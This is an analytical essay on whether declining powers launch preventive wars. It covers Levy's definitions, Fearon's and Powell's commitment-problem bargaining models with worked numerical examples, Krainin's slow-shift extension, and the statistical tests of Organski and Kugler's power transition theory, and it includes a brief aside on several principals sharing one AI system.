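# Do declining powers strike first? Power transition theory, the Thucydides Trap and the record of preventive war

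## What a preventive strike is, and how to count its frequency

A preventive strike is an attack that a state makes now because it expects its military power to decline relative to a rival's. The state can fight while its chances are still good, or it can wait, settle its disputes from a weaker position and risk a later war on worse terms. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the case for attacking as "better now than later", and says historians have found that logic in decisions for war over nearly three millennia. War damages both sides, so it is puzzling that they do not strike a bargain in advance. The usual explanation is a commitment problem, meaning that the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger.

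The question also arises when several people or groups, called principals, share one AI system. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that if the principals start with different beliefs, and the system's policy cannot be improved for one without making it worse for another, the policy must give more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers nations negotiating over a machine's policy. A principal that sees its weight falling may have the same reason as a declining state to break the bargain early.

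### Prevention and pre-emption

A power shift is any change in the relative power of two parties. A power transition is a shift large enough for a rising state to equal or overtake the leading one. A state can have a motive for preventive war without a full transition. Levy points out that even a limited shift can erode the stronger state's bargaining leverage, and that such a shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it would carry the rival over a military threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons. He expects full transitions to be more dangerous still, because the bigger the rival's future advantage, the more the declining state would have to concede later.

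Decline here is relative. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) noted that a state whose strength is growing may still have reason to attack a rival that is growing faster. Decline also depends on what leaders expect, even if they are wrong. German leaders in 1914 believed that industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to defeat. According to *Striking First* (2006), a RAND Corporation study of pre-emptive and preventive attack, they overestimated how fast the Russian economy was developing. Even so, Germany counts as a declining state in explaining their decision.

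Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. A state that responds to a rival's growth by finding allies, building up its own arms or reviving its economy has the same aim, but it is not waging preventive war. Other scholars define the term more broadly. Jonathan Renshon counts action to forestall any grave threat to national security, including a loss of status, and the historian Paul Schroeder adds wars to rescue an international order that is breaking down. Levy objects that such definitions group too many different causes together. They would also produce a higher count from the same history, so a figure for how common preventive war is means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

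A party strikes pre-emptively when it believes that its opponent will attack within days or weeks. *Striking First* describes the pre-emptor as wanting to strike first rather than second, and the preventer as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was pre-emptive, because its leaders expected their neighbours to attack. Its attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because it was aimed at a weapon that Iraq did not yet have.

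A government that expects an attack only in some distant year gains little by pre-empting now, since it can pre-empt later if the danger persists. A government considering prevention loses by waiting, because its prospects get worse in the meantime. The two decisions also require different knowledge. To decide on pre-emption, a government has to judge forces that already exist and whether the enemy has really decided to use them. Prevention requires a forecast of the balance of forces years ahead, and governments considering it tend to rely on a general view of what the rival is like, with little intelligence about its actual plans.

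Official usage has blurred the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. The United States' National Security Strategy of 2002 applied the word "preemption" to attacks on threats that had not yet fully formed, and the US and British governments described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive too. Under the older usage, that war was preventive because Iraq did not appear poised to attack. Some cases are mixed. Once the crisis of July 1914 began, German leaders had a reason to strike before the armies across the border did, as well as their older fear of Russia's growth. Pure preemption seems to be rare. *Striking First*, citing work by the political scientist Dan Reiter, calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguous case in a century.

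### A motive that comes in degrees

Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy rather than of preventive wars as a type, because most wars have several causes. The label would be accurate if fear of decline were enough to cause a war by itself, but Levy can think of no case where it was. That fear may have been necessary for a particular war, meaning that the war would not have happened without it, and his example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. But naming a war after one necessary condition is misleading if it had others. He still uses "preventive war" for convenience, to mean either the strategy or a war caused primarily by the preventive motive.

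Anyone who counts preventive wars therefore has to decide how large a part fear of a rival's growth must have played. One historian might include every war before which some minister worried about the rival's growth, while another might include only those in which that worry outweighed everything else. The first list could be several times as long as the second even if the two historians agreed on all the facts.

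### Who fired first and who wanted the war

A state can want a preventive war and still prefer that the other side start it. If the rival moves first, the state gets its war and escapes much of the blame, abroad and at home. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, insisted to his generals that Russia must mobilise first. As Levy's 1987 article recounts, he worried about Britain's reaction and believed that the Social Democrats would approve money only for a defensive war.

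The sequence of events cannot show such a motive. Suppose state B attacks because it expects state A to attack. A may not have wanted war, or it may have wanted war all along to stop B's rise. The observable behaviour may be identical in both cases, and only evidence about the aims of A's leaders can settle which it was. Levy also notes that this evidence is biased, because a government that wants conquest for other reasons may still claim to be forestalling a threat.

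Large datasets on war record which state acted first, but the answer depends on the coding rule. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) compares two standard datasets across 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. In the Correlates of War data, the initiator is the side that made the first attack in strength. In the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, it is the state that took the first militarised action, which can be just a threat or a display of force. Applied strictly, this second rule makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. The two datasets differ on the initiator in 22 of the 79 wars.

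Neither rule identifies the side that wanted the war, though each may suit some purpose. A test limited to initiators will miss any declining state that manoeuvred its rival into moving first.

### Two rates

Even a researcher who has settled on a definition and knows what every government expected must still calculate two different rates: the share of wars that involve an expected power shift, and the share of expected power shifts that lead to war. These can differ greatly. In an invented example of 1,000 pairs of states, one side expects to lose relative power in 200 pairs, and 6 of those go to war. Of the other 800 pairs, 2 go to war. Expected power shifts are then present in 6 of the 8 wars (75%), but only 6 of the 200 expected shifts (3%) lead to war.

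| Invented figures | War | No war | All pairs | Share that go to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side expects a shift | 6 | 194 | 200 | 3% |
| Neither side expects a shift | 2 | 798 | 800 | 0.25% |
| All pairs | 8 | 992 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Six of the eight wars, or 75%, involve an expected shift, so a historian who studied only the wars would find a declining state in most of them. But only 3% of the expected shifts lead to war, so an analyst who forecast war every time a state expected to decline would be wrong 97% of the time. Pairs without an expected shift go to war 0.25% of the time, so a shift still raises the risk twelvefold in this example.

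Bayes' theorem connects the two rates:

P(shift | war) = P(war | shift) × P(shift) / P(war) = 0.03 × 0.20 / 0.008 = 0.75

Because war is rare, wars that follow a shift in power can make up a large share of all wars, even if only a small fraction of shifts are followed by war.

The 75% alone would not even show that shifts are dangerous. If 750 of the 1,000 pairs in the example expected a shift, and the number of wars in each group stayed the same, three-quarters of the wars would still involve a shift. But 0.8% of pairs would go to war whether they expected a shift or not (6 of 750, and 2 of 250), so the shift would make no difference. Distinguishing this case from the original example requires counting the pairs that stayed at peace, both with and without a shift. Levy conceded in a 1987 footnote that a complete analysis would have to include cases in which the balance of power was not changing.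 There are certainly peaceful shifts to count, since Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) observes that historically power shifts have "only sometimes resulted in war".

Lindley's best estimate is that 23 of the 79 wars, or 29%, were pre-emptive or preventive. He started from the Militarized Interstate Disputes codings of which states were "revisionist", meaning that they sought to overturn the status quo. When a state content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one, he classed the war as pre-emptive or preventive, reasoning that such a state would fight only if it felt compelled to. There are 15 such wars, or 19% of the total. Adding 9 wars between revisionist states and 2 between status quo states, where the motive is less clear, gives an upper limit of 26 wars, or 33%.

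This classification is rough because it does not separate prevention from pre-emption or measure whether power was shifting. It also includes the Vietnam War, which Lindley acknowledges is odd but keeps to avoid tampering with the data. His check on the method is also doubtful. He found that the initiators of the 15 clearest cases held on average about 45% of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70% for revisionists who attacked status quo states. He took this weakness as a sign that the initiators were desperate, and so that the cases were correctly classified. But Levy argues that weak states rarely fight preventive wars against stronger rivals, because the case for fighting now depends on a good chance of winning now. The power figures fit states cornered into pre-emption at least as well as they fit states acting on fear of decline.

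Even taken at face value, the 29% figure is only a share of wars. Lindley warns that a type of war can be common among wars and still be infrequent if war is infrequent, and he restates his result as between 15 and 23 wars in 180 years. His data cannot show how many expected power shifts passed without a war in those years.

Real counts are more complicated than the invented table. A war that follows an expected shift may have had another cause, or the rising state may have attacked, so at most 75% of the wars in the example had a preventive motive. A count that requires a thousand battle casualties can miss limited strikes, such as an air raid on a reactor. The chance of war also depends on the length of the period. If it were 3% a year for twenty years, a pair would have a 46% chance of fighting at least once.

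Deciding which row of the table a pair belongs in is probably the hardest step. Researchers usually infer shifts from figures on armies, industry and population, which miss much of what has frightened leaders. Levy lists Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme, all sudden gains in military strength that the Correlates of War indicators do not adequately capture. A study that relies on such indicators will put some pairs in the "no shift" row even though one government was badly afraid of the future. If those pairs fought more often than most, the study will understate how much an expected shift adds to the risk of war.

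## Why a declining state may prefer war to a bargain

A rising state has good reason to offer concessions to avoid an attack while it is weak, so fear of decline does not by itself explain why the two sides cannot reach a bargain. The political scientist James Fearon complained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most accounts of preventive war skipped this question, and he answered it with a bargaining model that other researchers have since extended.

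### Some bargain always beats war

Fearon's simplest example has two players dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so any split that gives both of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

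Let the prize be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability p, and let the war cost the two states cA and cB. A expects p − cA from fighting and B expects 1 − p − cB, so both prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. The width of that range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, even when one state is much stronger. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war costs each state 0.1, both should prefer a deal that gives A between 0.8 and 1. On this reasoning, a change in power should change only how much each state gets.

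The result depends on the states not enjoying gambling and being able to divide the prize finely. Fearon thought truly indivisible prizes were rare, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), treats indivisibility as a commitment problem too. Suppose two states dispute a territory that they cannot divide, and A would win a war for it with probability 0.6. They could draw lots, with A given a 0.6 chance of winning, and each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, without the destruction. They don't do this because the loser of the draw might refuse to give up the territory.

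States can also miss a bargain because they misjudge each other. If both players in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value a fight at $80 and no split would satisfy both. Governments have reasons to bluff about their strength, so talking may not correct the mistake. But preventive war, as Fearon explains it, can happen even when both sides know how strong they are and how strong they will become. Their shared expectation of that change is part of the reason they fight.

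### What the rising state cannot promise

A model with two periods is enough to show the problem. In each period, states A and B divide a prize worth 1. A is the declining state. It would win a war in the first period with probability pH, but a war in the second with a lower probability, pL. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, so a war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both.

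If A fights today, it can expect 2pH − cA. Suppose it accepts peace instead. The most that B can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period B could fight and expect 1 − pL − cB, so B will not settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier. This leaves at most pL + cB for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + pL + cB to A, and A will fight if

2pH − cA > 1 + pL + cB

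or, after rearranging,

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1.

Suppose a declining state would win a war today with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of what is at stake by fighting. Whether a bargain is possible then depends on how far the declining state's chance of winning will fall.

| | pL = 0.5 | pL = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| War today is worth, to A | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most that B can concede today | 1.0 | 1.0 |
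| Most that A can count on later | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best possible peace for A | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2pH − pL − (cA + cB) | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If A's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.5, a large enough concession today keeps the peace. B can give A slightly more than 0.9 of the prize now, and A can expect up to 0.6 later. If A's chance will fall to 0.3, even the whole of today's prize is not enough. Both states would still prefer some deals to war. If A took 0.8 and B took 0.2 in each period, for example, A would get 1.6 in total and B 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from fighting today. But B could expect 0.6 from a war in the second period, so it would not accept 0.2 then, and A knows this in advance.

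The left-hand column assumes that A bargains well in the second period. Once A's chance of winning is 0.5, both states would accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If B could hold A down to 0.4, peace would be worth at most 1.4 and A would attack today after all. The condition therefore marks the point beyond which no bargain can work. Somewhat short of that point, peace depends on how hard the rising state presses its advantage. Fearon notes that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to greater demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now.

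The condition is equivalent to pH − pL > (1 − pH) + (cA + cB). If the costs of war are higher, it takes a larger future drop in A's chances of winning to make it attack. The same is true if A is weaker today. A state with only an even chance of winning today can never meet the condition in this two-period version, because receiving the whole prize for one period is worth so much to it. This agrees with Levy's argument that the case for fighting now depends on a good chance of winning now.

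Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The argument does not require it to fear an attack. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait, which he thinks the United States fought to stop an oil power from gaining leverage over it. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia. The war would be a doubtful case of preventive war under Levy's narrow definition, which requires a shift in military power.

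Fearon applies the same reasoning to 1914. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove Austria's and Germany's reason to attack. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. German leaders seem to have hoped early in the crisis that Russia would back down, and Fearon concludes that their fear of decline made them readier to take the risk. He does not claim that Russia's inability to commit itself caused the war on its own.

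### How large and how fast the shift must be

A model with only two periods exaggerates what a concession today can achieve. If the relationship will last for decades, one year's prize is a small part of what is at stake. Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. The rising state's chance of winning increases once, from p1 to p2, and then stays the same. Both states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before it, and in every period the rising state makes a demand that the declining state must accept or fight. With c as its cost of war, the declining state attacks in the first period if

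δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

Fearon summarizes this as a decline that is too large relative to the costs of war. For patient states, though, δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to zero and nearly any lasting shift in power is enough. One reason is that the one-time, fixed cost of war is trivial compared with an endless series of prizes. The other is that the rising state makes all the demands, so it keeps everything the two states save by avoiding war in later periods.

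Powell's version changes both assumptions. War destroys a fraction d of the prize in every later period, and the declining state makes the offers. If the rising state's chance of winning will increase by Δ, patient states are certain to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, and about 33 points if it destroys a quarter. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

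His general result compares two quantities. The bargaining surplus is the value of everything the states have to divide, minus what each could expect to secure by fighting, so it measures what peace saves. The other quantity is the growth, over one period, in what the rising state could secure by fighting. War follows if this growth is greater than the surplus:

δMR(t+1) − MR(t) > B − [MR(t) + MD(t)]

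where B is the total value of present and future prizes, and MR and MD are what the rising and declining states could secure by force at a given time.

The two-period example fits this test. The prizes are worth 2 in total, and the states could expect 1.5 and 0.3 from fighting today, so the surplus is 0.2. If A's chances fall to 0.5, the rising state's expected gain from fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and this increase of 0.1 is less than the surplus. If they fall to 0.3, the expected gain rises to 0.6. That increase of 0.3 exceeds the surplus, so no bargain survives. Speed matters as well as size because the test measures the change within one period. A 30-point shift in one year might meet the test when the same shift spread over fifteen years would not.

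### The same problem without a rising state

Powell traces the result to three conditions. The parties cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use force, or some other form of power, to lock in a share, but doing so wastes part of what they are dividing. And the share that each could lock in changes over time. Powell finds the same structure beyond disputes between states, in existing models of coups, long civil wars, and governments that protect a policy with bureaucratic rules before their opponents take office.

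Fearon also finds a commitment problem in pre-emptive war. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which shifts power against it. If war destroys a share d of the prize, patient states cannot avoid war when 2f(1 − d) > d. When a tenth of the prize would be destroyed, the threshold is a gap of about 11 percentage points between the chance of winning after striking first and after being struck first, even if neither army has grown. Fearon doubts that this is often enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages leave fewer workable deals and so make other causes of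 war more dangerous.

Conceding strategic territory can itself shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to extract more concessions, and the two countries fought the Winter War.

In a later, unpublished model that Powell describes, Fearon found that states disputing land never fight as long as each small transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. One side keeps demanding a little more, and the other is always just willing to accept. War becomes possible when a small transfer changes those odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell adds that the size of jump needed for war depends on who sets the terms. If the dissatisfied state makes the demands, patient states may fight over a jump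 of any size, but if its opponent makes the offers, the jump has to exceed d/(1 − d), the same threshold as for preventive war.

Rivalry inside a country can have a similar effect. Powell considers a government that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it settles. In an invented example, the state would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Whoever holds office must give the opposition a fifth of what the state has. The government has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles and a 90% chance if it wins a war. Fighting is then worth about 0.53 of the prize to the ruling faction. The best settlement the foreign rival would accept is worth only 0.41 to that faction, although the country as a whole would do better under it than in a war. The opposition could prevent the war by promising the ruling faction a larger share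 after it leaves office, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise.

Powell separates all of these cases from wars over the cost of deterrence, which can occur without a shift in power. Staying armed uses up resources every year, and a successful war would end that expense. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He apparently believed deterrence would work but worried about paying for it. A historian could easily class a war fought for that reason as preventive, since it too rests on the belief that fighting now is better than waiting.

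### Slow decline

Powell's emphasis on rapid shifts does not explain some fears of decline well. Russia's industrialisation frightened German leaders before 1914, even though industrial growth may move the military balance by only a percentage point or two a year. His test also gives only a sufficient condition for war, so a shift that fails it could still lead to war.

In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015), Colin Krainin analyses power shifts that can last any number of periods. He derives a sufficient condition for war that covers more cases than earlier models did. A relatively slow shift can cause war if it persists, though the war may come only after a delay.

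An invented example shows how small yearly declines can add up to a reason for war. Two states expect to divide a prize worth 1 in each of the next fifty years, and they value every year equally. War destroys a tenth of all that remains and gives the rest to the winner. The declining state would win today with probability 0.8, but its chances will fall by two points a year for fifteen years and then stay at 0.5. War today is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 50 = 36 to it. Suppose the rising state instead concedes the entire prize for the first fifteen years, which is worth 15. After that, the rising state would accept no less than it could expect from fighting, 0.5 × 0.9 × 35 = 15.75, which leaves the declining state at most 19.25 of the remaining 35. The best possible peace is worth 34.25 to the declining state, less than the 36 it expects from war.

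The odds in this example shift by no more than two points in any year, yet no series of concessions is enough to prevent war. This result depends on how far ahead the states look. If they cared only about the next thirty years, war today would be worth 21.6 to the declining state and the best peace would be worth 22.8, so a bargain would be possible.

War can be delayed when a shift in power starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall by half a percentage point a year for ten years, from 0.8 to 0.75, and then by four points a year for another ten. Waiting through the first year reduces the value of a war to the declining state from 36 to about 35.06, a loss the rising state can make up by conceding about 94% of that year's prize. After ten years, waiting one more year would reduce the war's value by about 2.1, which is more than the year's whole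 prize, and the promises that the rising state could keep would not cover the difference. The states therefore remain at peace for ten years and then go to war, as both expected.

Krainin's result shows that the commitment problem can arise even when states grow gradually, but it also makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who follows two states for only five years after one begins to catch up may classify as peaceful a shift that later leads to war. Another who measures the change in power just before the war may find almost none, because in this example the declining state attacks before the steep part of its decline.

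### A threshold, with peace below it

The theory predicts that states will revise their bargain and stay at peace if a shift in power is small compared with the costs of war, but will fight, whatever they offer each other, if the shift is large enough. A low rate of war among expected power shifts is therefore compatible with the theory, and likely if most shifts are modest or most wars would be very destructive. Nobody can directly observe the threshold above which states should fight. It depends on each side's chances of winning and on the cost of war relative to the prize, so a researcher who finds that a large shift passed peacefully can always suppose that the costs were high.

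The model also assumes that growth comes from outside the dispute and that both sides see it coming. But a state chooses whether to arm. If its rival could see the preparations and would attack to stop them, the state might do better not to begin. The danger of war then comes from arming that the rival cannot observe, the case Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyse.

Real governments are also unsure how far power will shift, a problem that Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub examine. Powell leaves uncertainty out on purpose, because he thinks explanations based on it misread some wars. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s partly because it did not know how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it concluded that it was not willing to give him what would satisfy him and became readier to fight, so better information would not have saved the bargain. But Powell's argument does not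 cover how a declining state will act if it thinks its rival's growth may stall, in which case waiting might do it no harm.

Finally, a rising state may be able to bargain over the sources of its power. Fearon notes that it can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength if this removes its rival's reason to attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory would sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, as an example. Thomas Chadefaux has modelled such bargains. They are easier to imagine for land or weapons than for a growing population or economy, which a government can hardly hand over and may be unable to restrain.

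## Organski and Kugler's power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). In his theory, the main source of danger is growth in population and industry. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler tested the theory on great-power wars. They expected war when a dissatisfied rising state draws level with the leading one, and they usually expected the rising state to attack. A war can therefore fit their theory even if the declining state did not strike first.

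### The hierarchy and the challenger

Organski pictured states as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and then the middle powers and the many small states. The dominant state uses its strength to set the rules of trade, territory and diplomacy to its own liking. According to the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, the great powers have less influence over other countries and receive fewer benefits from this order. Some accept this. Others, often those that grew strong after the rules were set, believe they deserve more, and Organski called them dissatisfied.

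In this theory, a state's power depends on how many people it has, how productive they are, and how well its government can draw on both. A populous country that industrialises can gain on the leader within a few decades, and the leader can do little about it. Organski was describing an age of uneven industrialisation. He thought that once every country had industrialised, large, sudden shifts in power would become less likely and scholars would need a new theory.

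The danger of major war arises only when a state dissatisfied with the international order reaches parity with the leader. A dissatisfied state that is much weaker cannot hope to change the order by force, and a state that has caught up has no reason to try if it is content with the order.

Balance-of-power theorists argue that rough equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning, while a state much stronger than its neighbours will be tempted to attack them. Organski replied that a dominant state has little need to attack, since the existing order already favours it, and that weak states dare not. *The War Ledger* argues that major wars begin because the two most powerful states grow at different rates, which unsettles all the others as well. It rejects both the balance of power and collective security as explanations.

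Neither claim follows from the bargaining model, in which some deal is better for both sides than war, whatever the balance of power. Parity would have to be dangerous for some other reason, such as uncertainty. William Reed argued in 2003 that states find it hardest to judge each other's strength and will when they are nearly equal, so they are more likely to disagree about who would win.

### Which side attacks

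In 1958 Organski expected an impatient challenger to attack before it had fully caught up. The tests in the 1980 book suggested that the wars came after the overtaking, but the challenger remained the likely attacker. Robert Gilpin and Dale Copeland expect the declining leader to attack, while it still has the advantage. We can't tell which of these views a war between two near-equal states supports without knowing which state wanted it.

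Organski and Kugler's theory gives preventive motives a minor part. In a passage of their book that the P2P Foundation reproduces, they wrote that one nation's gain in power frightens others and "induces them to try to reverse this gain by war", which is a preventive motive. They added that the gaining nation may instead attack to make its advantage permanent.

In 1914, Germany was rising relative to Britain but, at least in its leaders' eyes, declining relative to Russia. A researcher comparing pairs of states can therefore count the same German decision as support for Organski and Kugler when the pair is Germany and Britain, and as a possible preventive war when the pair is Germany and Russia.

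Douglas Lemke, who extended the theory to smaller states, allows that the rising state may not fire first or declare war, but says it usually provokes the war. Fogg disputes this in his master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009). He assembled more than 571,000 observations covering nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, and concluded that the revisionist side does not usually provoke such wars. He also found that faster shifts in relative power made war more likely, as Powell's model suggests. His data include many minor states, however, so his finding about revisionist states may not hold for great powers. A record of who initiated a war is also poor evidence of who wanted it, for the reasons Levy gives.

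The two accounts also differ on when to expect war. On Levy's reasoning, a declining leader should strike well before parity, while it can still expect to win. A cluster of wars when the challenger overtakes the leader, or afterward, would therefore be some evidence against the idea that declining leaders strike first.

Organski and Kugler also report in *The War Ledger* that the losers of major wars make up their losses in less than two decades, and that all the combatants end up about where they would have been without the war. They call this the phoenix factor. The bargaining models assume that the winner keeps the prize from then on. If the loser recovers, winning a preventive war brings only a temporary advantage, so the war may not be worth fighting.

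This assumption reverses the result of the fifty-year example used to illustrate Krainin's argument. In that example, war today was worth 36 to the declining state, and the best available peace was worth 34.25. Suppose that the winner of a war keeps the prize for only twenty years, after which the rising state is as strong as it would have been without the war. War is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4 for the first twenty years and at most 14.85 for the remaining thirty, or at most 29.25 in all, so the declining state should prefer the best peace. A victor that annexes its rival's territory or breaks up the rival state could expect its gains to last longer, so the phoenix factor weakens the argument for preventive war without refuting it.

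### Twenty cases, five wars

In *The Power Transition* (1989), Kugler and Organski returned to the evidence. They sorted pairs of leading powers by whether one was clearly stronger (preponderance) and, if the two were roughly equal, by whether one overtook the other.

| Relation between the two powers | Cases | Wars | Share with war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of one side | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 | 0% |
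| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All cases | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Every war in the table falls in the bottom group, as power transition theory predicts and balance-of-power theory does not. The table also includes pairs that stayed at peace, so it gives a rate of war among overtakings, which is one in two.

Each case is one pair of powers followed for about twenty years, so the same pair can appear several times and one war can appear under several pairs. The tests in the 1980 book cover only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. At least one of these wars must therefore account for more than one of the five cases of war. The First World War could account for several, for example, because Germany fought both Britain and Russia in 1914.

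The dates are inconsistent too. The table's heading gives 1860 to 1980, the text around it gives 1870 to 1980, and the deposited data cover 1870 to 1974 (Organski and Kugler, 1986, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974*). The starting year matters because a period that begins in 1870 leaves out the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria. The Franco-Prussian War began in July 1870, so figures that start in that year could not show whether Prussia had been catching up with France beforehand or had already passed it.

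If five wars had fallen at random among the twenty cases, all five would have landed in the overtaking group about 1.6% of the time. That would be fair evidence of a connection if the five were independent events, but some are pairs from the same war. Counting each war once and dropping the extra pairs raises the figure to about 3% if there were four separate wars, 7% if there were three and 15% if there were two.

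The table gives even less support to finer distinctions. Among the sixteen cases at parity, chance alone would put all five wars in the overtaking group about 6% of the time. The absence of war in the four cases of preponderance is very weak evidence, because five wars distributed at random would miss all four 28% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of war among overtakings runs from about 19% to 81%, and even that range assumes that the ten cases are independent.

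Three of the four wars also involve the rise of one country, Prussia and then Germany. Kim and Gates (2015) write in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that comparisons between China today and Germany a century ago have become routine. The table is not separate support for that comparison, because so much of it is drawn from German history.

The 50% also does not measure how often declining states attack. The table does not record which side wanted the war, and it covers only pairs near the top of the hierarchy, where there is more to fight over and alliances pull states into each other's wars. In 1980 Organski and Kugler found a significant link between overtaking and war among these "contenders", but not among all pairs of major powers.

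### Measuring power

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised serious objections to the 1980 test procedure and repeated the analysis with a new procedure and new data. Organski and Kugler had measured power by gross national product. Houweling and Siccama used data collected by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, which combined iron and steel output, coal production, energy use, population, urbanisation and the size of the armed forces. This time the link between power transitions and war was significant at the 5% level for all the major powers as well as for the three or four strongest. The theory did better in this test, but Houweling and Siccama changed both the data and the method, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

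Doran argued instead that a state's share of world power rises and falls along a curve, and that the danger comes at critical points, where the curve bends. A state whose rapid growth suddenly slows may still be gaining, but its leaders must give up the future they had planned for, and they may overreact. Houweling and Siccama returned to the dispute in *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War* (1991). They agreed with Doran that overtaking does not make war between two states more likely unless at least one of them is passing through a critical point. They also showed that he had changed the dates of several critical points, and that the changes strengthened the association between critical points and war.

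If Doran is right, the surprise matters most. That would be hard to reconcile with the bargaining explanation, in which both sides see the shift coming and fight anyway, and with power transition theory, which emphasizes the crossing of two growth curves. But the re-dating is a reason for caution, because a researcher who can move a critical point by a few years has considerable freedom to place it closer to a war.

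In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow finds no support for power transition theory in his own set of wars since 1648. Rising and dominant powers in those wars fought far more often for standing than for security.

Alliances make it harder to date when one state overtakes another. Kim and Morrow report in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that their statistical analysis requires counting allies' support as part of a state's strength. Declining states are likely to look for allies, so a rising state may pass its rival in output and population years before it passes the rival's coalition. A test based on domestic resources alone could therefore record a war as coming after the overtaking when it came before the rising state had passed the coalition.

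### Measuring dissatisfaction

The early tests measured power but not dissatisfaction, although the theory needs both. This left unexplained five cases in which one leading power overtook another without a war. A defender could say that the rising state must have been satisfied each time, citing the peaceful rise of the United States past Britain. But without a measure of satisfaction taken before the outcome was known, a defender could explain any peaceful overtaking this way.

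In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996), Lemke and Suzanne Werner treated an unusually rapid military build-up as a sign that a state was committed to changing the status quo. They also extended the theory beyond the great powers with a multiple hierarchy model, in which each region has its own hierarchy and neighbours compete over local rules while the great powers mostly leave them alone. They tested the model on South America as well as on the global hierarchy, and found that parity together with a commitment to change made war more likely.

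Lemke and Werner assigned states to regional hierarchies by estimating how far each could project force. As Fogg describes the method, a state's strength declines with distance, adjusted for how far an army could travel in a day on that terrain in that period. Lemke worked out travel speeds from sources such as missionaries' records. Beyond some cut-off, the model treats two states as irrelevant to each other. It places China and India in separate hierarchies because of the Himalayas, although the two fought a war in 1962. Fogg proposed replacing the cut-off with a sliding scale of relevance. Lemke's later book, *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), covers much more of the world and finds that parity raises the risk of war by different amounts in different regions, perhaps because the regions have developed unevenly.

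The regional tests reduce the worst weakness of the 1989 table, its dependence on a handful of wars and on Germany in particular. The measure of dissatisfaction is less convincing. A state may arm quickly because it wants to overturn the local order, but a growing state may also arm because it fears that a stronger neighbour will attack before its growth is complete, and the measure would count that state as dissatisfied too. A rapid build-up also shifts military power quickly, which gives the neighbour a motive for preventive war. The finding that build-ups near parity often precede war is therefore equally consistent with Organski's theory, in which the challenger arms and then attacks, and with the commitment problem, in which the challenger arms and its rival attacks to stop it.

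### Why grievances should not build up

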